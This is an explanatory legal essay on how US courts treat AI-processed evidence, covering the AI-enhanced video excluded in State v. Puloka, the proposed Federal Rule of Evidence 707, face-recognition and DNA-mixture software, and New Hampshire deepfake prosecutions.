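Enlarging a video requires pixels that the camera never recorded, whereas brightening it changes the recorded values by a fixed rule. Suppose a hand and whatever it holds take up 6 by 6 pixels in the original. At four times the height and width, they take up 24 by 24, so the software must produce 576 pixels from 36.

The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) publishes guidance for forensic examiners. Its *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* (2022) describes three standard methods of resizing images, which the table compares with AI enlargement.

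| Method | Where each new pixel comes from | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | A copy of the nearest recorded pixel | Curved edges look jagged |
| Bilinear | A weighted average of 4 nearby pixels | Edges blur and may gain a faint halo |
| Bicubic | A weighted mix of 16 nearby pixels | Some blur and halo can remain |
| AI enlargement | A prediction from the recorded pixels and patterns in the training data | It can add, change or remove detail |

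The first three methods use published formulas, so another examiner can repeat the work and get much the same picture. None of them adds detail that was missing from the recording. Nearest neighbour looks the worst, but SWGDE suggests it for small objects, such as a weapon in someone's hand, because the blocks show how little the camera captured.

An AI program has learned from many other images what sharp pictures usually look like. Given a dark smudge in a hand, it may draw a crisp phone or a crisp gun, whichever better fits those patterns. Resch's guide for defence lawyers, *When AI Invents the Pixels*, cites a 2024 paper by Regev Cohen and colleagues, which proved that the more realistic a restored image is, the less certain it is. A perfectly realistic one has at least twice the uncertainty left by the blur itself.

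A simple example shows why, using average squared error instead of the paper's own measure of uncertainty. Suppose a blurred spot is equally likely to have been black (0) or white (100). A program that fills in grey (50) is always wrong by 50, so its average squared error is 2,500. A program that must produce a realistic picture chooses black or white. It is right half the time and wrong by 100 the other half, so its average squared error is 5,000. The second picture looks better, but a viewer cannot tell which spots the program guessed wrongly.

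### What the two experts told the judge

The defence's analyst, Brian Racherbaeumer, was a filmmaker who had worked with video since 1993. He used Topaz Video AI, a program popular with filmmakers, and then Adobe Premiere Pro, an ordinary editing program. KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video* reports that he enhanced seven videos and the defence planned to use at least the bystander's video.

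CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka* summarises Racherbaeumer's testimony. He acknowledged having no forensic training. He did not know what videos the program had been trained on or whether it used generative AI, and he agreed that its algorithms were opaque and proprietary. He could not say whether forensic analysts used it. Topaz Labs, which makes the program, recommends against using its AI for forensic or legal work.

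The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who said that about half of his court appearances in the past decade had been for the defence. He testified that the software had multiplied the number of pixels in each frame by about sixteen and that some objects had changed shape and colour. The software had also removed information about how the phone had compressed the video. A phone stores some frames in full and builds others from neighbouring frames, and an analyst needs to know which are which before relying on the exact position of a hand in a frame.

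The changed shapes and colours are much better evidence against the AI version than the sixteenfold increase in pixels that lawyers often stress when discussing the case. The changes show that the AI version departed from what the camera had recorded. The increase in pixels is weak evidence, because a bicubic enlargement to the same size would also add fifteen pixels for every recorded one.

### The judge's reasons

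Washington follows *Frye*, so the defence had to show that the software was generally accepted in the relevant field. The defence argued that video producers accepted it. McCullough held that the relevant field was forensic video analysis, and that the defence had not shown peer review, reproducibility or general acceptance there. He also found that the video failed the state's rule on expert evidence.

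Applying the rules on relevance and unfair prejudice, the judge wrote that the AI version "does not show with integrity what actually happened". He concluded that any value it had as proof was substantially outweighed by the risk of misleading jurors, muddling the eyewitnesses' testimony and starting a "trial within a trial" about the software.

The choice of field was sensible, because film-makers want a picture that looks good and the jury needed an accurate one. But it disadvantages defendants, since SWGDE's members include many law enforcement agencies. If a technique must be accepted by a profession that works largely with the police, defence lawyers may have to wait for their usual opponents to approve it before they can use it.

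The relevance ruling goes too far, because relevance is a very low bar and an imperfect enhancement can still make a disputed fact slightly more likely. Some video tools combine information from neighbouring frames, so part of the added detail may have been correct. Nobody could tell the judge which part, and that was a good reason to exclude the video as unreliable or misleading.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel objects in *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* that the court imposed too heavy a burden by applying several evidence rules at once. But expert evidence ordinarily has to satisfy all of those rules, and the failure under *Frye* was enough by itself to exclude the video.

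### What the jury still had, and the verdict

The original phone video was already in evidence, and the judge noted that the defence's other expert could base his testimony on it. Police had also collected surveillance footage, witness statements and 31 cartridge casings. The Kent Reporter says that a forensic scientist and the state crime laboratory matched the bullets recovered from the three people killed to a single 9mm firearm. All three had been hit from behind.

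In early May 2024 the jury found Puloka guilty on all eight counts it considered, according to The Waterland Blog. On 21 June, McCullough sentenced him to life without parole under Washington's three-strikes law, because he had two earlier serious convictions. No appeal court had reversed the ruling on the video by December 2025, Resch reports.

The verdict does not show whether the sharpened video would have helped Puloka. The video might have shown that he was under attack for longer than the original suggested, but it would not have changed where the bullets entered. The ruling also protected the people he killed. Matthews, for example, could not have testified that his hand was empty if the software had turned a shadow in it into a weapon.

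### Pinch-to-zoom in the Rittenhouse trial

Lawyers had already argued about whether ordinary zooming adds pixels, at the 2021 trial of Kyle Rittenhouse in Wisconsin. Rittenhouse had shot three men, two of them fatally, during unrest in Kenosha, and said he acted in self-defence. While cross-examining him, prosecutors wanted to zoom in on drone footage that they said showed him raising his rifle. His lawyers objected that Apple's pinch-to-zoom function might create new pixels. Quinn Emanuel recounts that the judge, who said he knew less about the subject than anyone in the room, wanted an expert "within minutes". The prosecution could not produce one in time. The jury later acquitted Rittenhouse.

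Prosecutors said that zooming does not change the underlying pixels. That was true of the stored file, but the enlarged picture on the screen contained pixels that the drone never recorded. The useful questions were which formula the device used to create them and whether that formula could affect what the rifle seemed to be doing.

A ban on added pixels would be unworkable. SWGDE points out that televisions, monitors and phones routinely resize pictures to fit the screen without telling the viewer. If the courtroom screen in *Puloka* had more pixels than the phone video, the jurors who watched the "original" saw added pixels too. SWGDE advises examiners to prepare an enlargement before trial using a known method and to bring both versions to court. If the prosecutors had done this, they could have answered the objection without having to find an expert during cross-examination.

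Forensic Focus' *Image Enhancement Is an Essential Part of Forensic Video Analysis* criticises the suspicion cast on bicubic interpolation in the Rittenhouse trial, and warns against bending science to suit one side's legal needs. The objection in Rittenhouse was much weaker than the one in *Puloka*, where an expert had compared the original and enhanced videos and found real differences.

A California appeal court accepted video enhanced by conventional methods. Advocate's *Video-tracking evidence is admissible in California* describes a case in which an expert named Fredericks, apparently the same man, had improved the quality of surveillance footage, corrected its proportions and added tracking. The court held that his work was not a new scientific technique, so it did not have to pass California's version of the *Frye* test.

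### Whether a validated AI method could be admitted

McCullough's reasoning does not permanently rule out AI enhancement. The defence lost because it had no evidence that this program worked on this kind of footage, and better evidence could change the result. Forensic Focus' *Can AI Be Used for Forensics and Investigations?* argues that AI may be acceptable in some forensic contexts within tight limits. *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence* (Newman, 2024) reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's litigation section supported the ruling but expected courts to accept similar technology eventually.

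A validation study could start with clear footage of known scenes, such as people holding guns, phones or nothing. Researchers would degrade it to look like a shaky phone video, run the program, and compare the result with the clear original. They could report how often the program put a weapon in an empty hand or removed a real one. Examiners would also have to keep the same software version and settings. Resch notes that some AI tools can give different results each time they process the same video, which would let an analyst run a clip ten times and bring only the most helpful result to court. A defendant facing an enhanced video should therefore ask for every version the analyst made.

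Fixing the settings makes the program's output repeatable, but a program that draws a gun in the same empty hand every time is still wrong, so the error rates matter more. In states that follow *Daubert*, a judge could give strong test results a lot of weight before most analysts had adopted the method, whereas under *Frye* the defence might have to wait until they had.

Waiting for validation will probably hurt defendants more than prosecutors. Few people charged with murder can pay for a validation study, while a state crime laboratory can carry one out and use the results in many cases. If only police laboratories have validated tools, only prosecutors will have clearer pictures to show the jury, unless courts give the defence access to the same software. The constitutional right to present a complete defence gives defendants an argument for that access, though a weaker one for admitting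 a video that nobody has tested.

Excluding the enhanced video did the defence little harm in *Puloka*, because it still had the original and could have hired a forensic analyst to enlarge it conventionally. Exclusion would do more harm if the original were too poor to show anything useful, but an AI program would then have less recorded detail to work from, and more of its output would be guesswork.

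One compromise would be to show jurors both versions and warn them that software had added detail to the enhanced one. That might work for a validated tool with a known error rate, but with an untested tool the judge would have nothing specific to warn them about, and jurors might struggle to disregard a sharp picture of a gun once they had seen it.

### Rulings and guidance since 2024

A trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, but *Puloka* seems to be the main American decision on the subject. Resch, who writes for the defence, wrote in December 2025 that no published US decision had approved video enhanced with generative AI as trial evidence. Trial judges often admit exhibits without publishing an opinion, so some enhanced videos may have reached juries. In 2026 Hansen still used *Puloka* to distinguish acceptable changes, such as adjusting brightness, from AI that fills in missing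 detail.

Forensic guidance has been consistent with the ruling. SWGDE's *Image Processing Guidelines*, issued in 2015, accept changes to an image if the examiner preserves the original, works on a copy, records the steps well enough for a similarly trained person to obtain comparable information, and presents the result as processed. They also say that completely lost information cannot be replaced. Racherbaeumer's version could meet the requirements to preserve the original and present the result as processed, but he could not explain the main step. SWGDE's 2022 document urges caution with machine-learning methods because other examiners may struggle to identify and repeat what the software did. According to Resch, the group had not adopted a standard for generative enhancement by the end of 2025.

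These guidelines do not separate acceptable from unacceptable processing by whether it happens inside the camera. Digital cameras process an image heavily while creating it, as the 2015 guidelines acknowledge, and newer phones use AI for some of this processing. A phone that sharpens faces while recording could raise the same problem as Topaz, but there would be no untouched original to use instead. Neither *Puloka* nor the guidelines settle what a judge should do with such a video.

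A New York bill, A1338, would set a more specific rule for AI-generated and AI-processed evidence in criminal and civil cases, according to Quinn Emanuel. An expert would have to testify that rigorous testing had shown the system to be reliable in comparable settings, and other admissible evidence would have to substantially support the item. The testing requirement resembles the validation study described above. A defendant whose only evidence of self-defence is the video could struggle to meet the requirement for supporting evidence.

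The newest guidance, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026) from the US standards agency NIST, covers images that investigators prepare for face recognition systems. It explains that some generative tools add "artificial pixel information" that makes an image look better. If police sharpen a blurry face this way and then search for a match, the system may rely partly on features that the generative tool invented, yet the resulting score would look like an independent identification.

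## Proposed Rule 707: AI findings offered without an expert

Suppose a stranger robs a woman in a car park at night, and a security camera records part of his face. A police officer uploads a still to a face recognition program. It returns an old booking photograph of a man who lives nearby, with a similarity score of 93 out of 100, and police arrest him. At trial the officer tells the jury that the program matched the robber to the defendant. The officer has had an afternoon's training on the software and does not know how it compares faces or how often it is wrong.

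The dispute in the car park case is about whether the printout is correct, not whether it is fake, so draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes would not apply. The rules on expert evidence may not apply either, because the officer gives no opinion of his own and only repeats the program's finding. In *State v. Puloka*, the judge could apply those rules because the defence called the man who had sharpened the video. Proposed Rule 707 would require the prosecution to show that the program's finding meets the standards for an expert's opinion.

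### Why the existing rules may not stop the officer

The hearsay rule does not exclude the match, because it covers only statements made by a person. Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that require specialised knowledge, but the officer can reply that the opinion is not his. Prosecutors may not need the officer to testify, because a written certificate under Rule 902(13) can show that the printout came from the program, although it does not show that the program was right.

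The Justice Department argues that judges can already exclude unreliable AI findings under three other rules. Daniel Capra found all three inadequate in a memorandum to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules for its May 2026 meeting. Rule 901(b)(9) mentions accuracy, but it is an authentication rule with a low standard of proof. The appeal over the Apple AirTag shows how little evidence can satisfy it. The witness had tested the tracker once, by mailing it to her brother, before she mailed one to herself and followed it to the defendant's home. The court held that this was enough, although she could not explain how the device worked. A single test is reasonable for a tracker because anyone can go to the address and look, but a jury has no comparable way to check a face match.

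When judges weigh evidence under Rule 403, they generally have to assume that the jury will believe it. In *United States v. Evans* (2013), an appeals court held that a trial judge had made a legal error by using Rule 403 to exclude a birth certificate he did not trust. If jurors believe the face match, it is strong evidence of who the robber was, so the test favours admitting it.

The department also suggested Rule 611(a), which lets judges control how lawyers question witnesses and present evidence. Capra had once listed 25 kinds of orders that judges had issued under the rule, and none excluded evidence for being unreliable.

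Some judges reach a sensible result anyway. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), a drug-trafficking case, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of encrypted messages that European police had intercepted, supported only by a certificate. Defence experts said AI had probably helped create the spreadsheets. The judge refused to admit them without more proof of their origins and accuracy. Capra thought the judge had arguably treated a question of reliability as one of authenticity. A judge who applied the low authenticity standard as written might have admitted the spreadsheets.

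### The 2025 text and the comments on it

The committee published its first version of Rule 707 in August 2025. It applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert, if the same finding would have counted as expert testimony from a human. The party then had to show that the finding met the requirements of Rule 702. The text exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

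The comparison with a human expert limits the rule much more than the phrase "machine-generated" does. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, gave the committee an example involving Cellebrite, a program that police use to copy phones. A plain copy of a phone's messages may need no expert. If police feed those messages into an AI tool that infers who the defendant's main associates are, the tool is doing an analyst's work, and the judge should hold it to the same standard as an analyst.

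Many people who commented on the draft missed this limit, and some feared that the rule would cover emails and faxes. Of the 59 written comments, three supported the rule outright, 27 supported it subject to changes and 27 opposed it. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, complained that the wording covered "every type of machine imaginable" and doubted that tests written for human experts would suit AI. Capra answers the second point convincingly. If AI had its own reliability test, a judge might exclude a program's finding when an expert relied on it but admit the same finding when it was offered without an expert.

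The Justice Department called the rule premature and pointed to only "a handful of anecdotal cases". Owens replied that federal defenders were already seeing AI findings come in through case agents who could not explain them. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) described police officers who testify that they used a tool as they were trained to, without knowing how it works. The two sides may be counting different things, because there is usually no written opinion when nobody objects to an exhibit or the judge rules from the bench. Owens and the ACLU are better placed to notice those cases than someone who searches published rulings.

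The department also warned that prosecutors might need two experts, one to interpret a result and another to vouch for the software. That objection applies to Rule 702 rather than Rule 707. In *Jackson v. NuVasive* (2025), a patent case, a judge excluded a damages expert who could not explain how one of his tools had calculated its scores. A stronger objection is that hearings would concern the tool rather than one expert's opinion, so a single ruling could influence many later cases. The department worried that this would encourage tactical litigation, but defendants have at least as much reason to worry, because prosecutors use the same software repeatedly and can choose a case with a poorly funded opponent for the first hearing.

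Other critics thought the rule would let in too much. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that promotes free enterprise and limited government, argued that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. It wanted a standard higher than "more likely than not" when a non-expert offers a computer's conclusion. The ACLU supported the rule but wanted an expert in every case, partly because the documents describing a tool often come from the company that sells it to the police. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers said the draft gave parties a reason to leave experts out.

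Capra replied that the law already lets parties offer AI findings without an expert and that Rule 707 would add an obstacle. He is right about the law, but the critics had a point. Lawyers could easily have read the rule as an invitation to do without experts, because it mentioned evidence "offered without an expert witness" and did not state that an expert was normally necessary.

### The redraft of May 2026

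The committee considered three ways to answer this objection at its meeting on 7 May 2026. They differed in whether an expert had to satisfy the judge that the AI was reliable and whether an expert also had to testify before the jury.

| Version | Expert evidence for the judge | Expert witness in front of the jury |
|---|---|---|
| One | Always required | Not required |
| Two (preferred) | Ordinarily required | Not required |
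| Three | Always required | Required |

Under Version Two, a judge could rely on other proof of reliability only "in exceptional circumstances". The committee's note gives the example of convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. Capra had argued that a rule requiring an expert in every case would become outdated as testing improved. Andrea Roth, the law professor who first suggested Rule 707, pointed out that the expert might not have to testify under this wording, since judges often accept experts' affidavits at pretrial hearings.

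The redraft replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence", which it defines, following a 2020 Act of Congress, as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. It also replaces the exemption for simple instruments with an exception for facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof, such as a distance from Google Maps. The Justice Department called that exception subjective and told the committee it would rather have no Rule 707.

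A party would also have to give reasonable notice before using AI evidence, so that the other side had a fair chance to answer it. The draft has no exception for good cause. Roth wanted one, because a defendant may not realise until the trial has begun that he needs such evidence. Suppose the car park defendant learns during the trial that police ran a second search that identified another man. Without an exception, the judge might exclude that result for late notice, although police had it all along. The defendant would also need an expert to show that the search was reliable, since Rule 707 would bind both sides.

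### What a judge would ask about the software

In its note, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules says a judge should usually consider, among other things, whether the examples used to train a system adequately represent the people in the case. Training data can mislead a program in unexpected ways. In a 2024 article on expert evidence from AI, Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito describe a program that seemed to recognise pictures of horses but was detecting a copyright tag that appeared only on those pictures.

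The judge should also ask whether anyone has validated the system in conditions like those of the case, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it. The system should keep records that let someone else audit or reproduce the result. The opponent should get about as much information as a human expert would have to disclose, and should be able to examine the system, for example through a research licence.

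If nobody can explain how a system reached its answer, the committee's note advises judges to exclude the answer in most cases. The party offering it can overcome this if an expert describes how the system was trained and validation studies show that it rarely errs. The note is right to accept proven reliability in place of a full explanation. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney, writing in 2025 about AI as courtroom evidence, cite the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who suggest that most people would rather board an aircraft that has flown safely a hundred times than one that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe.

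The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, asked to add the question of whether anything went wrong in the particular run. In the car park case, even an excellent record would be little evidence that the program's result was right if the officer had first used a generative tool to sharpen the robber's face.

### Applying the questions to a face match

A face recognition program turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how close two lists are. A score of 93 does not mean there is a 93% chance that the photographs show the same man.

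The best face recognition programs are very accurate with good photographs. NIST tested 127 programs in 2018, and the most accurate failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches. That figure covers only searches for people whose photographs were in the database. If the robber has never had a booking photograph, the correct result is no match, but a program set to return its closest candidates will return innocent people.

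A large database makes this worse. If a program wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 pairs of strangers, a police search of five million photographs will produce about 50 false matches, and the closest of them may look very much like the robber.

NIST also found, in a 2019 study of 189 programs, that many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces when comparing one photograph with another. In database searches, African American women had higher rates of false matches, though some of the most accurate programs showed little difference between groups. Both studies are old, and they tested programs rather than police departments. A prosecutor should therefore produce test results for the version that police used, on images as dark and partial as the still from the car park. Answering the committee's questions about training data and similar conditions would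 require roughly that evidence.

In *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), a man sued over his arrest and imprisonment in St. Louis, which he said rested largely on a mistaken face match. According to his complaint, most people in the database were people of colour who had received traffic tickets, and the officers had no training in the software. A federal judge allowed his claim over the lack of training to proceed. Capra cites the case as an example of the danger that Rule 707 addresses.

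In *People v. Reyes* (2020), a Manhattan judge applied the *Frye* test to face recognition. The judge wrote that police could use the technology to find suspects but that its matches were not admissible at trial, because experts did not agree that they were reliable enough to identify someone in court.

Police mostly use it this way, and Rule 707 would do little about that. After the search in the car park case, an officer could put the defendant's photograph in a line-up of six and show it to the woman. If she chose him, the jury might hear about her identification but not about the program. But the program selected him because he looked like the robber, so she would be likely to pick him even if he were innocent. Her identification would seem to confirm the match, even though the match was the reason his photograph was in the line-up. Her honest mistake could send an innocent man to prison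 and leave the robber free.

The defence needs to know about the search in such a case. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to disclose information about a face recognition program, including its error rates. The program had led police to a robbery suspect, whom two witnesses then picked from photographs. That kind of disclosure would help the car park defendant more than a rule on admissibility, because prosecutors do not have to justify the match under Rule 707 if they never offer it to the jury.

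### Applying the questions to mixed DNA

DNA from a gun or a door handle often comes from several people. Laboratory testing produces a chart of peaks, each marking a genetic variant, and more DNA produces taller peaks. With three or four contributors, some variants overlap and others may be missing. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele try a very large number of combinations of genetic profiles and calculate how well each explains the peaks.

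The result is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the peaks are if the defendant and, say, two unknown people contributed with how probable they are if three unknown people did. A ratio of 1,000 means that the peaks are 1,000 times as probable if he contributed as if a third unknown person did instead. As with a flag from a deepfake detector, the odds that he contributed also depend on the other evidence.

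*United States v. Gissantaner* (2021) shows how much a case can depend on such a program. Prosecutors charged Daniel Gissantaner with possessing a gun, which an earlier conviction barred him from doing. Police had found it in a chest belonging to someone he lived with. The DNA on the gun came from three people, and STRmix attributed about 7% of it to him, with a likelihood ratio of 49 million. The trial judge excluded the result as unreliable, but a federal appeals court reversed, finding that scientists had tested and peer reviewed the software and that laboratories generally accepted it.

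The court cited a study that compared mixtures with the DNA of 300,000 people known not to have contributed. STRmix correctly excluded 99.1% of them. For the remaining 0.9%, about 2,700 people, it produced ratios that supported their being contributors, though mostly weakly.

Those tests support the method, but they cannot confirm a figure as large as 49 million. If the software's model is correct, the ratios of non-contributors average 1, so at most 1 in N of them should score N or higher. A higher rate would push the average above 1. But even if none of 300,000 people had scored that high, it would show only that the true rate was probably below about 1 in 100,000. Support for a larger ratio depends on the model being right. An expert should therefore give the jury both the ratio and the rate at which the software has wrongly included people in tests. The ratio also gives no information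 about how the DNA reached the gun, which matters when the defendant shared a home with its owner.

Validation in similar conditions is also a serious question here. In 2016 a council of scientific advisers to the US president concluded that studies had validated such programs only for mixtures of up to three people, where the person of interest had supplied at least 20% of the DNA. Gissantaner's share was about 7%. STRmix's developers and many laboratories later published results from 2,825 mixtures of three to six people, which extended the evidence well beyond those limits. The ratios became less informative when there were more contributors or less DNA from the person of interest. A judge applying the committee's note would give this study considerable weight, but less than a similar study done without the developers' involvement.

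Each laboratory must also show that the software works with its own equipment. In *People v. Hillary* (2016), a New York murder case, the judge excluded a STRmix result because the state police laboratory had not done its own validation of the program. The defendant was later acquitted. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court held that a murder defendant's expert could examine TrueAllele's source code under an order protecting the company's trade secrets. Capra prefers such orders to refusing disclosure, because a party that uses a program's finding should not be able to stop the opponent from testing it.

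A DNA analyst almost always testifies, so Rule 702 already governs these results, and Rule 707 would matter only if prosecutors offered the printout without an analyst's testimony. Even then, Rule 707 might not apply. STRmix calculates probabilities from a statistical model that people designed, so a prosecutor could argue that it makes no "predictions, recommendations or decisions" and is not AI. Roth warned of this risk with older software, such as programs that measure blood alcohol. The 2025 wording would clearly have covered STRmix, but the committee narrowed it to reassure people about their emails. The committee's note should state that the narrower wording still includes forensic software of this kind.

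### The problem of cross-examination

Even if a judge finds the face match reliable, there may be nobody to question about it at trial. The defendant's right to confront witnesses offers little help, because the output is not a person's statement. LCJ, the civil litigation group, asked the committee to consider whether AI evidence that a judge finds reliable can be properly tested at trial without an expert witness.

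In its note, the committee suggests some substitutes. The defence could call its own expert, produce studies of the program's errors, or show that the program gave inconsistent answers. The judge could tell jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. An earlier draft of that instruction also told them not to assume that it was unreliable, but the committee removed those words. All of this helps a defendant who can pay for an expert. A poor defendant could use the instruction, but an officer who only ran the program would be unable to answer most of the defence lawyer's questions.

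Some AI systems, such as chatbots, can answer questions, while others, such as face recognition programs, cannot. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a trust, an expert had checked his calculations with Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot, and could not remember what he had typed. The court entered the same question several times and got a different figure each time. When asked whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, Copilot replied that experts should verify them. This exposed the problem, but it was not cross-examination. A chatbot takes no oath and cannot commit perjury, and its explanation of an earlier answer is new text that may not describe how it produced that answer.

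### Bellin's alternative: treat AI statements as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, would instead extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, making them inadmissible unless an exception applied. In his abstract, published in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he accepts that the rules work well when an expert relies on AI. He sees a gap when an ordinary witness repeats an AI's output, for example when a victim or police officer testifies that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. If a neighbour had reached that conclusion, the hearsay rule would normally stop the witness from repeating it.

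The attraction is that exclusion becomes the starting point. In the car park case, the prosecution would have to find an exception for the match. The most flexible one, Rule 807, requires sufficient guarantees that the statement is trustworthy, and the statement must be more valuable as proof than other evidence the party could reasonably obtain. A prosecutor who could have called a qualified examiner would struggle to meet the second condition. The judge would not have to decide whether the program's output resembled expert testimony, although lawyers would still have to argue about what counts as AI.

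The committee thinks the hearsay rule is a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But the hearsay exceptions regularly admit statements by people whom nobody can cross-examine, including the dead, which weakens this objection.

The exceptions cause more difficulty, because many rest on assumptions about people. One exception admits a description of an event made while the speaker was watching it, on the theory that there was no time to forget or invent anything. Suppose a security camera's software writes "man draws knife" as a man takes out his phone. The caption would seem to fit the exception, but its speed is no evidence that the software can tell a knife from a phone. Judges would still need to ask about training data and error rates, which Rule 707 would have them do directly. Bellin's approach seems better suited to a witness who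 consulted a chatbot, and Rule 707 to specialised forensic software.

### Where the proposal stands

Rule 707 is not law in the federal courts. In May the committee unanimously agreed to keep working on Version Two and to discuss it at the October 2026 symposium, alongside the deepfake rule. It also agreed that the changes were large enough to require another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that month that no version could take effect for more than three years. According to Bellin's abstract, posted on the day the committee met in October, the 2025 text did not survive its comment period. If officials shelve the AI project, as Law360 suggests they may, they would shelve both Rule 707 and the deepfake rule.

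States can act without waiting for the federal rule, as Utah has with its own Rule 707, but Bellin says they have not agreed on a solution. In a federal court today, the car park defendant's best argument would be that the officer is giving an expert opinion without being an expert, which Rules 701 and 702 forbid. Judge Paul Grimm and Maura Grossman, who support the proposed federal rule, told the committee that it would reinforce that principle. Without it, a judge who accepts that the officer is only reporting what the program displayed could let the jury hear about the match.

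## The New Hampshire deepfake trial: proving that an image was made by AI

In a deepfake trial, the prosecutor has to convince jurors that a recording is fake, rather than genuine as with a threatening voicemail. When falsity is part of the definition of the crime, the prosecutor must prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. New Hampshire held its first trial of this kind in September 2026, over an alleged deepfake of a police officer's voice, and the jury acquitted the defendant.

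### The case against Jaxen Cole

In September 2025, a grand jury indicted Jaxen Cole, then 21, over a video posted on 14 February that year, the Laconia Daily Sun reports. Cole, of Gilford, performs motorcycle stunts on social media. Prosecutors said he had taken body camera footage from a Laconia police officer, John Skehan, and altered the officer's voice. In the video, the officer asks a man at the police station, presumably Cole, why he had been "taking off" up a hill. The officer then appears to tell him "you are obviously the best at what you do" and to praise his videos. The caption asked whether the officer would be his valentine.

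Cole faced two counts of fraudulent use of deepfakes, a class B felony under a law that took effect in January 2025. In November 2026, a New Hampshire jury convicted a state representative, Bryan Morse, of class B felonies that each carried a maximum sentence of 3½ to 7 years, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *NH Rep. Bryan Morse convicted of sharing private sexual images without consent* (2026).

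The New Hampshire General Court's *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes* law requires proof that the defendant knowingly created, distributed or presented a deepfake of an identifiable person in order to embarrass, harass or defame that person, or to cause some other financial or reputational harm. The law defines a deepfake as media in which someone's face, body or voice "has been digitally altered" so that the person seems to be someone else, or to say or do something that never happened. This definition does not mention AI. The law exempts impersonations that people perform without AI, as well as satire and parody.

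Before trial, the prosecutor, Alexander Smeaton, called the video an AI deepfake that Cole had used to humiliate an officer "for likes on social media". Cole pleaded not guilty and rejected a plea offer. His lawyer, Allison Ambrose, told The Laconia Daily Sun that the video was satire or parody and that the state and federal constitutions protected it. She did not argue in that statement that Skehan had really said the words.

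The jury found Cole not guilty on both counts, as Martin reports in *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*. Juries do not give reasons for an acquittal. Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, treats the verdict as a sign of how hard it is to prove that content came from AI. That explanation is doubtful, because the prosecution had to prove that someone had digitally altered Skehan's voice, not that the content came from AI, and the police had the original body-camera footage to compare with the post.

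The prosecution's case looks weaker on the requirement of a harmful purpose. The officer in the video says nothing cruel or disgraceful, and a juror could have thought that Cole was only joking. The satire exemption would also have helped him. In New Hampshire, once there is evidence for an ordinary defence, prosecutors must disprove it beyond a reasonable doubt. If the judge treated satire that way, Cole only had to leave the jurors with a reasonable doubt about whether the video was satire.

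In June 2025, a jury in the same county court had acquitted another defendant, the political consultant Steven Kramer, of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate in a case about a cloned voice. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that Kramer admitted arranging the calls, which used an AI voice resembling President Biden's and reached thousands of voters two days before the state's 2024 primary. Nobody disputed where the voice came from. Kramer instead argued that the law on voter suppression did not apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary.

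New Hampshire's law also creates a separate felony if a deepfake leads to the arrest of the person it depicts. The offender must then pay that person's legal costs, or repay the state if it funded the defence. If the former husband in the voicemail example had been arrested because of a cloned voice, the law would give him a remedy that the federal Hyde Amendment usually would not. The law would not cover fabricated text messages like those in Lisa Chase's case, because it requires a deepfake to alter a face, body or voice. A defence lawyer might argue that a voice generated from nothing has not been "altered", though a court would probably reject such a narrow reading.

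### When AI is an element of the crime

A state might make it a crime to publish a sexual image of someone "made with AI". If a man then posted a nude picture of his former wife and she said it was fake, he could answer that it was a real photograph, or that he had pasted her face onto another body by hand. Either answer, if true, would defeat the charge, although the harm to her would be much the same.

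The prosecution could easily get the picture before the jury under the low authentication standard, but a conviction is much harder to win. The Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that the prosecution must prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, and here one element is how the defendant made the picture. A detector would seldom be enough to prove that, because even a good one can leave a reasonable doubt about a particular picture.

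Evidence that someone used a generator is much better. *Jury Convicts Springfield Man of Receiving Child Pornography* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Missouri, 2026) describes a case in which prosecutors had such evidence. In June 2024, a customer in a coffee shop in Springfield, Missouri, reported that another customer, Jeremy Koppenhaver, was trying to make child sexual abuse images with AI. Police seized his laptop. Data from the images showed that he had used an AI image website to depict female celebrities as children being abused. Investigators also found sexual images of real children and searches for more. In June 2026, on the second day of trial, a federal jury took about 50 minutes to convict him of receiving child pornography and producing obscene images.

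The prosecution in that case did not have to prove that the images came from AI, because the obscenity offence also covers drawings and paintings. The data mattered because they linked Koppenhaver to making the images. Most victims will not have evidence this direct. A woman who finds a fake of herself on an anonymous account has no witness who saw someone make it, so police must identify the account holder and then find that person's devices or records from the website that generated the image.

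Prosecutors can sometimes avoid having to prove that AI made a fake by charging the defendant over its effects. In the Pikesville case, the former athletic director first faced charges that included theft, stalking and retaliating against a witness, according to AP's *Former school athletic director gets 4 months in jail*. None of those crimes depends on the use of AI, and neither does disrupting school operations, the misdemeanour of which he was convicted. The drawback is that he was convicted of an offence against a school, not against the man whose voice he was accused of faking.

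### The Take It Down Act

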